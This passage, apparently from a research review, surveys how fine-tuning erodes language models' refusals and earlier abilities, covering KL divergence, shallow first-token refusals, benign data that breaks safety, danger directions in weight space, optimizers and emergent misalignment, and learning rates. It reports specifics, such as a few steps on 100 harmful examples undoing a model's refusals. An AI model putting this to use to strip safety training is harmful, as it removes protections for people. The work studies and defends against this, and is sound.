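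*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains the difference with a model that mixes old and new behavior. The share of old behavior is zero at the optimum of supervised training on new data alone. If a fraction λ of the training data shows the old behavior, the share at the optimum is λ. Reinforcement learning towards a target that includes the old behavior can preserve that behavior without such data. These results describe the optimum, which a short supervised run may not reach.

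### On-policy data and the training budget

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models of 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following (the IFEval test), general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They measured forgetting on two sets of safety prompts as well as on other abilities. Except in Llama models trained on instruction following, removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference, so they attribute the reduced forgetting to the on-policy data.

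One of their supervised methods, Self-SFT, trains on correct answers sampled once from the starting model. In the three-answer example, this dataset would be 75 percent A and 25 percent B, which matches the correct policy closest to the starting model. Yet Self-SFT caused a great deal of forgetting. On instruction following, the 1-billion-weight Llama ended 52.4 nats from its starting point under Self-SFT, compared with 2.6 nats under reinforcement learning.

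A likely reason is that real answers are long texts with many possible wordings. A few samples per prompt can't cover them all, and a run that fits those samples closely makes the other wordings less likely. Data from the starting model therefore doesn't guarantee a small KL, and the training budget still matters. When Chen and colleagues cut the Self-SFT learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, the model forgot less, but even after ten epochs instead of two, it didn't perform as well on the target task as it had at the higher rate.

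Supervised fine-tuning on new answers that the current model generated at the start of each epoch matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning and caused little or no forgetting.

### How well the law holds elsewhere

The same study gives the most direct objection to the law. Chen and colleagues estimated the KL on 100 examples per task, in the direction the law uses, and found a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting across all models, methods and tasks. A linear fit therefore explains only 27 percent of the variation in forgetting. Their figures for two small models show where the relation fails. Each cell gives the KL in nats, then the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

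| Model and task | Self-SFT | SFT on another model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

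Reinforcement learning has the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row. Between the two supervised methods, however, the one with the larger KL caused less forgetting in four of the six rows, so forgetting does not always increase with KL. The amount of forgetting at a given KL also varies by task. Llama lost nothing at 70.6 nats on Countdown, while Qwen lost 14 points at 3.0 nats on MMLU. Values as large as 70.6 nats are presumably totals over whole answers, so differences in answer length could explain some of the scatter.

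Replications in 2026 are mixed, and none repeats the original design exactly. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, taught new facts to chat models of 7 and 8 billion weights. On synthetic news, per-token KL correlated positively with forgetting, at 0.22 to 0.54. On biomedical text, three of the four correlations were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55. But each correlation rests on only six runs and would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5 percent level, so these results neither confirm nor refute the law.

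Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, used the same 3-billion-weight Qwen model and science questions as the original study. Their reinforcement learning model forgot less than the supervised one even though its KL from the starting model was larger. This may not contradict the original study, because they measured KL on the old tasks rather than the new one, and their reinforcement learning run continued from the supervised model. They suggest that preserving internal circuits matters more than KL. After two epochs, the reinforcement learning model retained 72.5 percent of the attention heads in the original circuit, compared with 59.0 percent for the supervised model.

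A third comparison used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that forgetting rose with KL under this method but was unrelated to KL under reinforcement learning. But the models trained with reinforcement learning forgot almost nothing, so there was little forgetting for KL to predict. Evolution strategies also moved the weights about a thousand times as far as reinforcement learning did, which suggests that extreme weight changes could still be a warning sign.

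*Denser ≠ Better* (2026), a later study of models that learn from their own outputs, explicitly assumes the law, so its conclusions about forgetting aren't further evidence for it.

### KL on which prompts?

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, offer a reason why new-task KL might fail. A model forgets an old task when its behavior changes on that task's prompts. Changes on the new prompts indicate this only if the two tasks are similar enough. They prove that the loss on an old task is at most

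B × √(H × KL / 2)

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum answer length in tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes), and KL is the average per token on the old task, with the old model as P. For a reward between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, guaranteeing a loss of no more than 10 percentage points requires a KL of at most 0.0001 nats per token. The bound is useful for showing what to measure, but it is too loose to set a practical limit.

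They then trained vision-language models on a sequence of five recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. In this setting, models trained with reinforcement learning did forget earlier tasks. A KL penalty computed on the new task's prompts didn't prevent this, and it slowed learning of the new task.

Penalties have given uneven results in supervised fine-tuning too. In the news experiment by Padmanabhan and colleagues, a KL penalty raised the instruction-following score of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model from 64.4 to 70.0, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but lowered that of an 8-billion-weight Llama from 68.1 to 64.9. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports better results from combining a weak penalty with replay, which mixes data resembling the model's earlier training into the new data.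 With LoRA, the combination cut forgetting more than sevenfold on average while the model learned the new task equally well.

### Larger models and safety

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) studies safety itself and covers the widest range of model sizes. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion weights, and a Mistral model, to behave safely. They then fine-tuned the models on school math for one or two epochs, with and without LoRA, at learning rates of 10⁻⁶, 6 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁵. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as per-token KL from the safety-trained model grew. Near 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness nearly collapsed in all the models. The researchers describe small learning rates and early stopping as implicit ways of controlling KL, and most of the settings they tested kept KL below 0.3.

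This supports the general idea across a useful range of settings, but the larger models kept more of their safety and helpfulness. A KL limit found on a small model may be wrong for a large one. Shenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, saw the same basic trade-off in supervised runs with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. They compared forgetting with new-task accuracy rather than with KL, so the two results can both be true.

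The choice of teacher also matters at this scale. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), supervised training on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a 12-billion-weight Gemma model than in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. The paper attributes this to the Qwen model's closer match to its teacher. None of these experiments tests the law on a frontier model.

### Training settings as a KL budget

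If output change is what counts, the learning rate and the number of steps are just one way of spending a KL budget. Sampling from the model, LoRA and an explicit penalty are other ways of limiting the spending. Near the starting weights, the KL is approximately

½ × Δᵀ F Δ

where Δ is the change in the weights and F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each combination of weights. Doubling a small movement in a fixed direction thus quadruples the KL, while a move in a direction that doesn't affect the outputs costs nothing. Two runs with the same learning rate and number of steps can spend very different amounts if their data push in different directions.

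Researchers who claim that "the model kept its refusals after 500 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵" should therefore also report the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, as reinforcement learning researchers already do when they plot reward against KL. They should specify the direction of the divergence, the prompts used to measure it, and whether it is per token or per answer.

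The choice of prompts used to measure KL is especially important for safety. In the earlier example, a model's refusal rate on a harmful request fell from 99 to 50 percent, and the KL was 0.64 nats with the starting model as P. If one prompt in a thousand is such a request and the model's other answers don't change, the average KL is only 0.00064 nats. A developer who measures KL only on ordinary customer prompts could miss the loss of refusals entirely.

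## The view that data and the direction of change matter most

The direction in which fine-tuning changes a model may matter more for safety than the size of the change, whether measured in weights or in outputs. If refusals depend on a small part of what a model has learned, a slight change there could do more harm than a large change elsewhere. The training data would then matter more than the learning rate or the number of steps, because the data largely determine the direction of each update.

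### Refusals depend on the first few tokens

Aligned chat models tend to begin their refusals with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1 percent of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize."

These openings account for much of a model's safety. The pretrained version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers began its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent, because text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore succeed by changing little more than the opening. It apparently does so, since the KL divergence between the aligned and pretrained models on harmful answers was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

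A small movement of the weights can undo such a shallow change. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64. The harmful-response rate rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. Under Adam, with a typical weight magnitude of 0.02, six steps at that learning rate move the weight vector by at most about 0.6 percent of its length.

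The outputs also changed most at the first few tokens, and an average over whole replies can hide this. If the divergence is 2 nats at each of the first five tokens of a 325-token reply and zero afterwards, the average is 0.03 nats per token, a tenth of the level at which Sabbaghi and colleagues saw helpfulness nearly collapse.

To test whether the opening really is the weak point, the researchers protected it during fine-tuning. Their modified loss multiplies the gradient at token t by

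w_t = 2 × σ(β_t × (ln p_start − ln p_now))

where σ is the logistic function, and p_start and p_now are the probabilities that the starting model and the current model give to the target token. The multiplier begins at 1 and shrinks as the target token becomes more likely than it was at the start. A larger β_t makes it shrink faster. They set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its gradient keeps 2 percent of its strength at β = 2 and 89 percent at β = 0.1.

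With this loss, the 100 harmful examples raised the harmful-response rate to only 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent under ordinary fine-tuning. When the model was fine-tuned on a harmless task, summarizing conversations, the rate was 3.2 percent with this loss and 23.4 percent without it, and the model learned the task almost as well. So a model can change a good deal in the later part of its replies and still refuse. This means that the position of the change within the reply matters. The amount of output change may still matter too, since the modified loss also limits that.

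### Reverting toward pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a more general reason why alignment is fragile. They treat a language model as a compressor of its training data. According to their theorem, when a small new dataset is added, the model's fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast. They call this elasticity, by analogy with two springs in series, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same force.

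The theorem does not include the learning rate or the number of steps. It describes a model that compresses all the datasets together, whereas real fine-tuning happens after earlier training and usually without access to the earlier data. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which the paper lists as its main theoretical limitation. The theorem is better read as an analogy than as a prediction about any particular run.

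In one experiment, researchers saved three checkpoints while fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model, then trained earlier checkpoints on text from later ones and later checkpoints on text from earlier ones. Training backward, toward an earlier checkpoint, gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two runs in each comparison fit different texts, so part of the gap could be because one text was easier to predict.

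In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers started out safer, but they lost safety faster and ended up less safe. The decline then leveled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model returning close to its pretrained behavior. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But unsafe examples would make a model less safe with or without elasticity, the tendency to return to pretrained behavior. A cleaner test would fine-tune on harmless data and check whether the outputs move toward those of the pretrained model.

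### A few samples do most of the damage

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, ran such a test. They started with Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers, and measured the length of each sample's gradient in the aligned model. In separate runs, they then trained the model on the 3,000 samples with the longest gradients, 3,000 near the median, or 3,000 chosen at random. Every run used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and three epochs.

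| Model and samples | Harmful-response rate | KL, pretrained model | KL, aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, longest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, near median | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, longest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, near median | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

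Before fine-tuning, the rates were 2.1 percent for Qwen and 3.2 percent for Llama. With the same settings and amount of data, the choice of samples changed the final rate about threefold. The most damaging samples left the model closest to its pretrained version, as elasticity would predict. But they also left it furthest from the aligned version, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the change's direction from the effect of its size.

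The problem with these samples was the length of their answers, not their content. The answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the middle group, and many came from classification tasks or simple factual questions that the aligned model would have given longer answers to. A very short answer puts all of its training signal on the opening tokens, where refusals are most vulnerable. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* that a few outliers in harmless data weaken refusals far more than random samples do, and that the damage depends on the learning rate.

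Bach and colleagues argue that the samples themselves matter more than the size of their gradients. Clipping, which caps the length of the gradient before each step, lowered the harmful-response rate of a Qwen model from 36.7 to 31.2 percent at best, while filtering the samples lowered it to 10.2 percent. This comparison is weaker than it looks because they trained with AdamW, whose steps hardly shrink when the gradients do.

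Filtering also reduces the number of training samples. When the researchers replaced Dolly with another harmless dataset, Alpaca, the rate was 39.8 percent with ordinary training, 19.0 percent with randomly selected samples and 10.4 percent with filtered ones. Random selection, which doesn't use gradients, therefore achieved roughly 70 percent of the improvement that filtering did.

### Drift along a danger direction

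Direction is hard to define in a space with billions of dimensions. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defined it by training two extra copies of each model. One copy learned to prefer safe answers, and subtracting the original weights from its weights gave a safety direction. The other learned to imitate unsafe answers, which gave a danger direction. As a check, they moved the original weights along the danger direction, and all three models they tested became less safe.

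They then fine-tuned the models on harmless data and measured how far the weights had moved along each direction V by step t:

p(t) = (θ_t − θ_0) · V / ‖V‖

In all six combinations of three models and two datasets, movement along the danger direction grew throughout training, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero or turned slightly negative. When Qwen3-8B was trained on Dolly, its safety score, assigned by a separate model, dropped only from about 5 to 4 during most of the drift, then fell below 1 even though the drift was slowing. If this pattern is common, the same amount of drift does much more harm late in a run than early, which is a good argument for stopping early.

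The drift is harder to interpret. If a run keeps moving the weights in one direction, its movement along any partly overlapping direction will also grow. The harmless runs and the danger direction both came from supervised training, while the safety direction came from a method that compares pairs of answers. Some of the overlap between the harmless runs and the danger direction may therefore reflect what supervised training does to weights in general. The drift also grew with the size of the dataset, but every run lasted ten epochs with batches of 8, so larger datasets also meant more steps. A run on 50,000 examples took 62,500 steps, against 3,750 for 3,000 examples.

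A second experiment makes a better case for direction because it scores training examples without counting the size of their updates. For each example, Wang and colleagues computed the update it would cause on its own and scaled that update to length 1 in each weight matrix. The example's risk score is the update's component along the danger direction minus its component along the safety direction. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on five groups of 1,000 Dolly examples, ordered from the highest scores to the lowest. The harmful-response rates were, in that order, 71.3, 29.5, 10.2, 7.3 and 2.6 percent.

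The researchers trained all five copies with the same learning rate, number of examples and number of epochs. Direction alone predicted the harm better than direction and size together. When the researchers left out the scaling, so that larger updates counted for more, the rates were 13.1, 31.6, 41.3, 16.9 and 0.6 percent, and the score no longer put the groups in order of harm.

The method ordered the groups correctly in 10 of 12 tests, but this somewhat overstates its accuracy. The scores depend on which checkpoint supplies the gradients, and the researchers sometimes switched checkpoints when their first choice predicted poorly.

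### Random updates of the same size

A more direct control is to move the weights as far as fine-tuning does, but in a random direction. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, did this with Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights. They first fine-tuned it on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. Averaged over three runs, a safety classifier then flagged 17.9 percent of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2 percent before fine-tuning. The classifier detected no change in English.

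For one run, they built two random updates, each the same size as the real update in every part of the network. They also applied the real update at a fraction of its strength.

| Change to the weights | Rise in flagged Korean answers (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real update | 14.1 | 9.6 to 18.9 |
| Three quarters of it | 9.3 | 5.2 to 13.4 |
| Half of it | 5.5 | 2.1 to 8.9 |
| A quarter of it | 3.8 | 1.0 to 6.5 |
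| Random update 1 | 0.3 | −1.0 to 1.7 |
| Random update 2 | −0.3 | −2.1 to 1.4 |

The size of the weight change alone can't explain the rise, since a quarter of the real update had a greater effect than a full-sized random one. But moving further in the real update's direction was worse every time, so small steps and short runs could still protect a model by limiting how far its weights move in a harmful direction.

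The random updates also left the model's general ability intact, with scores of 6.34 and 6.37 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.32 before any change. This would be expected if most directions in weight space barely affect the outputs, because a random update consists mostly of such directions. The result therefore fits equally well with the view that only output change matters and the view that direction matters. Distinguishing the two would require enlarging a random update until its KL divergence from the starting model matched the real update's.

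The size of the rise is also uncertain. Three native Korean readers from outside the team, who didn't know which model wrote which answer, each found a rise, but only about 40 to 75 percent as large as the classifier's. Nikkumbh and colleagues didn't have anyone read the answers from the randomly changed models. Since real fine-tuning changes a model's style, and style seems to affect the classifier's scores, the true contrast between fine-tuning and random change is probably smaller than in the table.

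### Optimizers and the shape of an update

If the direction of change matters, the optimizer should too, because different optimizers turn the same gradients into different updates. In *Evil Spectra* (June 2026), Jason, Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney tested this on emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behavior that can follow training on a narrow bad task.

They first compared 12 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 270 million to 235 billion weights. Above 1 billion weights, the misalignment rate was about the same regardless of size or family, though other researchers dispute this. Their main experiment combined four sizes of Qwen3 with four optimizers, four datasets and two batch sizes.

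The misalignment rate varied sevenfold with the optimizer. Lion, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses the averaged gradient only to choose the sign of each change, caused the most misalignment. Muon, which works on whole weight matrices, preserved alignment best. A lower training loss generally came with more misalignment, but the optimizers still differed at the same loss. Learning rate and batch size, by contrast, seemed to affect alignment only through the final loss.

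The proposed explanation concerns the shape of the LoRA update. One can write any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part of the update responds to one pattern v in the layer's input and adds one pattern u to the layer's output. The singular value σ is the strength of that part, and the full list of strengths is the update's spectrum. A LoRA update of rank 32 has at most 32 parts with nonzero strength.

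Two rank-4 updates can have the same overall size but very different singular values. For example, one could have values of 9.85, 1, 1 and 1, and the other four values of 5. Overall size depends on the sum of the squares, which is about 100 in both cases. The largest value contributes 97 percent of that sum in the first update, while each value contributes a quarter in the second. Adam and Lion produced concentrated updates like the first. Muon makes the singular values of each step nearly equal, and those of its final updates were also nearly equal.

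To test whether concentration causes misalignment or only correlates with it, the researchers added a penalty to the loss that favors a flatter spectrum. The penalty restored much of the alignment under Adam and Lion with almost no increase in training loss, and with Adam it removed all the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Jason takes this as evidence that a concentrated change may be necessary for emergent misalignment as well as sufficient.

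Two results don't fit this simple account. Lion with the penalty still did much worse than Muon, so something besides the spectrum must differ between them. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) had the most concentrated spectrum, yet its models were far better aligned than the others, and the penalty made them worse. The SGD models had also fit the training data much less well, which makes them hard to compare with the others.

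Muon's success is also hard to reconcile with the theory of implicit regularization. Under that theory, protection comes where the new data give little support and the weights barely move, but Muon scales up those weak directions at each step to match the strong ones.

### The optimizer is itself a training setting

*Evil Spectra* is evidence that the direction of change matters, but it isn't evidence that training settings are unimportant, because the optimizer is itself a setting. A misalignment rate measured only under Adam may not hold under Muon, so the experiments replace a hidden dependence on one setting with a hidden dependence on another.

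Among datasets already known to cause emergent misalignment, the choice of optimizer often made more difference than the choice of dataset. This fits poorly with the claim that data matter most. Optimizers are also hard to separate from their settings, since suitable settings turn Adam into SGD with momentum or into a method that uses only the gradient's sign. The researchers mostly used default settings, so they could have missed large effects from other settings.

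The learning rate matters even if it affects misalignment "only through final loss". Developers usually fix the number of epochs rather than a target loss, so a run with a lower learning rate will often end at a higher loss and with less misalignment. The results of another experiment contradict the claim that the rate has no further effect at the same loss.

When Wang and colleagues grouped Dolly examples by risk score, the data determined which model became most harmful, and the learning rate strongly affected how harmful it became. In the main experiment, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the 1,000 riskiest examples led to a harmful-response rate of 71.3 percent. At 10⁻⁵, the same examples led to only 13.9 percent, less than the second-riskiest group had produced at the higher learning rate. The order of the five groups was the same at every learning rate they tried.

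In the Korean experiment, however, careful settings helped much less. Nikkumbh and colleagues found a rise of 14.1 points at their usual learning rate, 13.1 at half that rate and 16.5 at double. Halving the number of epochs increased the rise to 21.0 points, and doubling it reduced the rise to 11.3. Each figure comes from a single run, so the apparent benefit of longer training may be noise. Still, neither a shorter run nor a lower learning rate preserved this model's refusals.

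## Does the learning rate matter at the same training loss?

A model fine-tuned at a low learning rate usually learns less from its data in a given number of steps. If it also keeps more of its old behavior, the low rate itself may have protected that behavior, or the model may just have learned less. Comparing runs at the same training loss helps separate these explanations. If the learning rate matters only by limiting how much the model learns, two runs that fit the data equally well should keep about the same amount of their old behavior.

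### Forgetting in four small models

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, made this comparison with four pretrained models of about 1 billion weights each: OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3. They fine-tuned the models on the preferred answers in Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, using AdamW and batches of 256. After 20 steps of warmup, each run kept a constant learning rate, so differences in schedule couldn't affect the comparison. A run ended when the validation loss did not improve in three checks, or after 30,000 steps. They also measured average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of science knowledge and common sense during training.

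All four models lost accuracy on these tests. At the same training loss, the models trained at higher learning rates had lost more. This extra forgetting must come from finite steps, batch noise or AdamW, which gradient flow leaves out.

On a second dataset, Tülu 3, accuracy dropped quickly at first and then stayed nearly level while the loss kept falling, so early stopping would have helped little unless it came very early.

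Equal training loss also doesn't guarantee equal progress. A high constant learning rate keeps the weights jittering around good values, which raises the measured loss. A high-rate run may therefore have to move its weights further to reach the same loss as a low-rate run, and that extra movement could cause some of the extra forgetting. Briefly lowering the rate before each measurement would remove most of the jitter.

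The experiment also doesn't rule out that only the change in a model's outputs matters. Two models can fit the fine-tuning data equally well and still differ in their KL divergence from the starting model, and Rofin and colleagues didn't match their runs on KL. They also started from raw pretrained models and measured knowledge, not refusals, so their result applies to safety only if models lose refusals in the same way they lose knowledge.

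### Why larger steps could cause more drift

To see what the learning rate changed inside the models, Rofin and colleagues compared each model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning. At a given layer, they found the k directions along which the activations vary most, first in the starting model and then in the fine-tuned one. The mean principal angle measures how far the second set of directions has rotated away from the first:

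MPA = (1/k) × Σ arccos(σ_i)

Here σ_i are the singular values of the product of the two sets of directions. The MPA is zero if the directions haven't changed and π/2 if the new ones are all perpendicular to the old ones. With k = 1, it is the angle between two lines.

At the same training loss, higher learning rates rotated the activations further. A check on Gemma 3 with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into more interpretable features, gave almost the same result. The researchers interpret the runs with low learning rates as close to the lazy regime, in which a network's internal representations hardly change.

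Most of the difference arose early, so they examined the first 100 steps. They moved the weights only part of the way through each step and measured the loss and rotation at each point. On average, rotation grew in proportion to the distance moved, while the fall in the loss leveled off.

Suppose that a step of size a rotates the activations by a and lowers the loss by a − a²/2, in arbitrary units. A step of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.095, so it rotates the activations by about 1.05 units for each unit of loss reduction. A step of 1 lowers the loss by 0.5, so the ratio is 2. If the rotations add up from step to step, the run with large steps rotates the activations 1.9 times as far to reach the same loss.

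The rotations may not add up, because later steps can undo earlier ones. Extra movement also doesn't necessarily harm old abilities. In the earlier least-squares example, a single large step moved the weights further in total than gradient flow did at the same loss, but only about half as far in the weakly supported direction. The argument explains why large steps cause more change overall, but the evidence that this change did harm is the measured loss of accuracy.

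Rofin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a diagonal linear network, a regression model in which each of 100 coefficients is the product of two trainable numbers, w_i = u_i × v_i. The pretrained model used features 23 to 66, and the new task needed features 0 to 45. There were fewer examples than features, so many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. Small and large learning rates both reached nearly zero loss, but large ones erased much more of features 46 to 66, which only the pretrained model used.

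A short calculation shows how step size can affect which solution the network reaches. If g is the gradient with respect to w_i, one step of plain gradient descent multiplies u_i² − v_i² by

1 − η²g²

This difference stays constant in gradient flow but shrinks with finite steps. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps roughly halves the total shrinkage. Rofin and colleagues cite theory by Even and colleagues that large steps make such a network behave as if it had started from smaller weights. Networks that start from small weights tend to drop features that aren't needed to fit the new data.

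### Why the same rate can be harsher on another model

The effect of a learning rate also depends on the model's pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of OLMo-1B's pretraining. Later checkpoints were always better before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 percent worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent worse on a science test. They call this catastrophic overtraining. For each checkpoint, they used the learning rate that worked best on the new task, so a poor choice of rate for the later checkpoint is unlikely to explain the result.

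They trace the effect to growing sensitivity. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, the models with more pretraining got worse by a larger amount. A simple linear model suggests why. Suppose that pretraining learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest, and that someone then adds noise of variance γ² to two weight matrices of size d by d. Learning a further feature of strength σ changes the loss after the noise by at least

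(2dγ² − σ) × σ

Once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², learning another one adds more damage from noise than it is worth.

Rofin and colleagues propose that the cause is instead the decay of the learning rate during pretraining. Their explanation uses sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. Plain gradient descent is unstable along a direction whose curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so a high pretraining rate keeps the model out of sharp regions. As the rate decays, this limit rises and sharpness can rise with it. During later fine-tuning, a step of a given size causes more drift in a sharper model.

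Calculating sharpness exactly takes too much compute for a large model, so the researchers estimated it by adding a little noise to the weights and measuring the KL divergence between the outputs before and after. This estimate rose during pretraining in five model families. In two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, it stayed flat during a long phase at a constant learning rate and jumped during the final decay. SmolLM3 checkpoints from the decay also showed a jump in forgetting after 500 steps of fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated their step-by-step analysis with OLMo checkpoints, fine-tuning a later checkpoint had the same effect as raising the learning rate.

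The researchers' most direct test of cause and effect failed. They continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate decaying to zero over the second half. Sharpness followed nearly the same course in both runs and even fell slightly. They suspect that the runs were too short or that their substitute training data affected the result, and they don't claim to have proved causation.

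Earlier evidence also suggests that decay isn't the whole explanation. Public checkpoints differ in their current learning rate as well as in their amount of pretraining, so Springer and colleagues trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, and decayed the rate to zero in every run. Sensitivity still grew with the number of pretraining tokens. Longer runs spend more steps at low rates, so decay could still contribute, but the final rate alone can't explain the result.

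Model size may matter as well. Under the same fine-tuning setup, Springer and colleagues saw no overtraining in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens.

The same fine-tuning settings can affect one starting model much more than another. If a chat model still refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, its developer can't assume that its successor will too, especially if the successor was pretrained for longer. Neither study measured refusals, but the noise test takes little compute, and a developer can run it on both models before reusing old settings.

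### A fixed low rate or one that follows the loss

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, recommend using a low learning rate to reduce forgetting. They trained three models of 3 and 4 billion weights on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations with worked solutions, and chose the checkpoint that did best on the medical task. Lowering the rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ reduced the models' average score on the task from 0.56 to 0.53, but raised their average on general tests of math, programming and instruction following from 0.38 to 0.69. One of the models, Gemma3-4B, did better on both at the lower rate.

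A higher learning rate also worked for some tasks. When the researchers trained models to classify shopping results by giving only the label, without reasoning, 5 × 10⁻⁶ did about as well as 10⁻⁶. They attribute this to the smaller number of "hard" tokens, those to which the model initially gives a low probability.

Lin and colleagues also derived a bound for a fixed improvement Δ on the new task, which comes close to a comparison at matched loss:

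forgetting ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

Here λ is the size of each step's change in the output distribution, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. A lower learning rate shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged, so the model may still forget something even when the steps are tiny.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, dispute both the theory and the advice. They object that the bound assumes a limit on each step's change and uses an approximation whose errors add up over the run. A lower learning rate needs more steps, so the accumulated error can cancel its benefit.

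Their own bound covers one step of plain gradient descent. The step can harm an old answer only as far as it moves the weights, and the distance moved is the learning rate times the length of the gradient. The gradient, in turn, is proportional to the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the target ones. Pinsker's inequality, which relates such gaps to KL divergence, limits this gap to √(2L), where L is the loss on the current batch. Together these give

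forgetting per step ≤ C₁ × η × √L + C₂ × η² × L

for constants C₁ and C₂ that depend on the network. At a constant rate, the bound is loosest at the start, when the loss is high. Prashant and colleagues keep its main term constant with a schedule called FINCH:

η = min( η_base / √(L̄ + ε), 5 × 10⁻⁵ )

where L̄ is a running average of the batch loss and ε prevents division by zero. If the loss falls from 4 to 1, the rate doubles. Ordinary schedules do the opposite after warmup and lower the rate as training proceeds.

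They tested FINCH on three tasks that were largely new to the models: facts about 200 invented authors, undergraduate chemistry, and following instructions in Galician. Each table cell gives the score on the new task in percent, then the average change on four general benchmarks in percentage points. The Galician score is how often a judge model rated the answer at least as good as the starting model's, with ties adjusted so that the starting model scores 50.

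| Model and task | Standard training | Low learning rate | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, new facts | 83.5; −9.6 | 65.8; −1.5 | 83.3; +0.1 |
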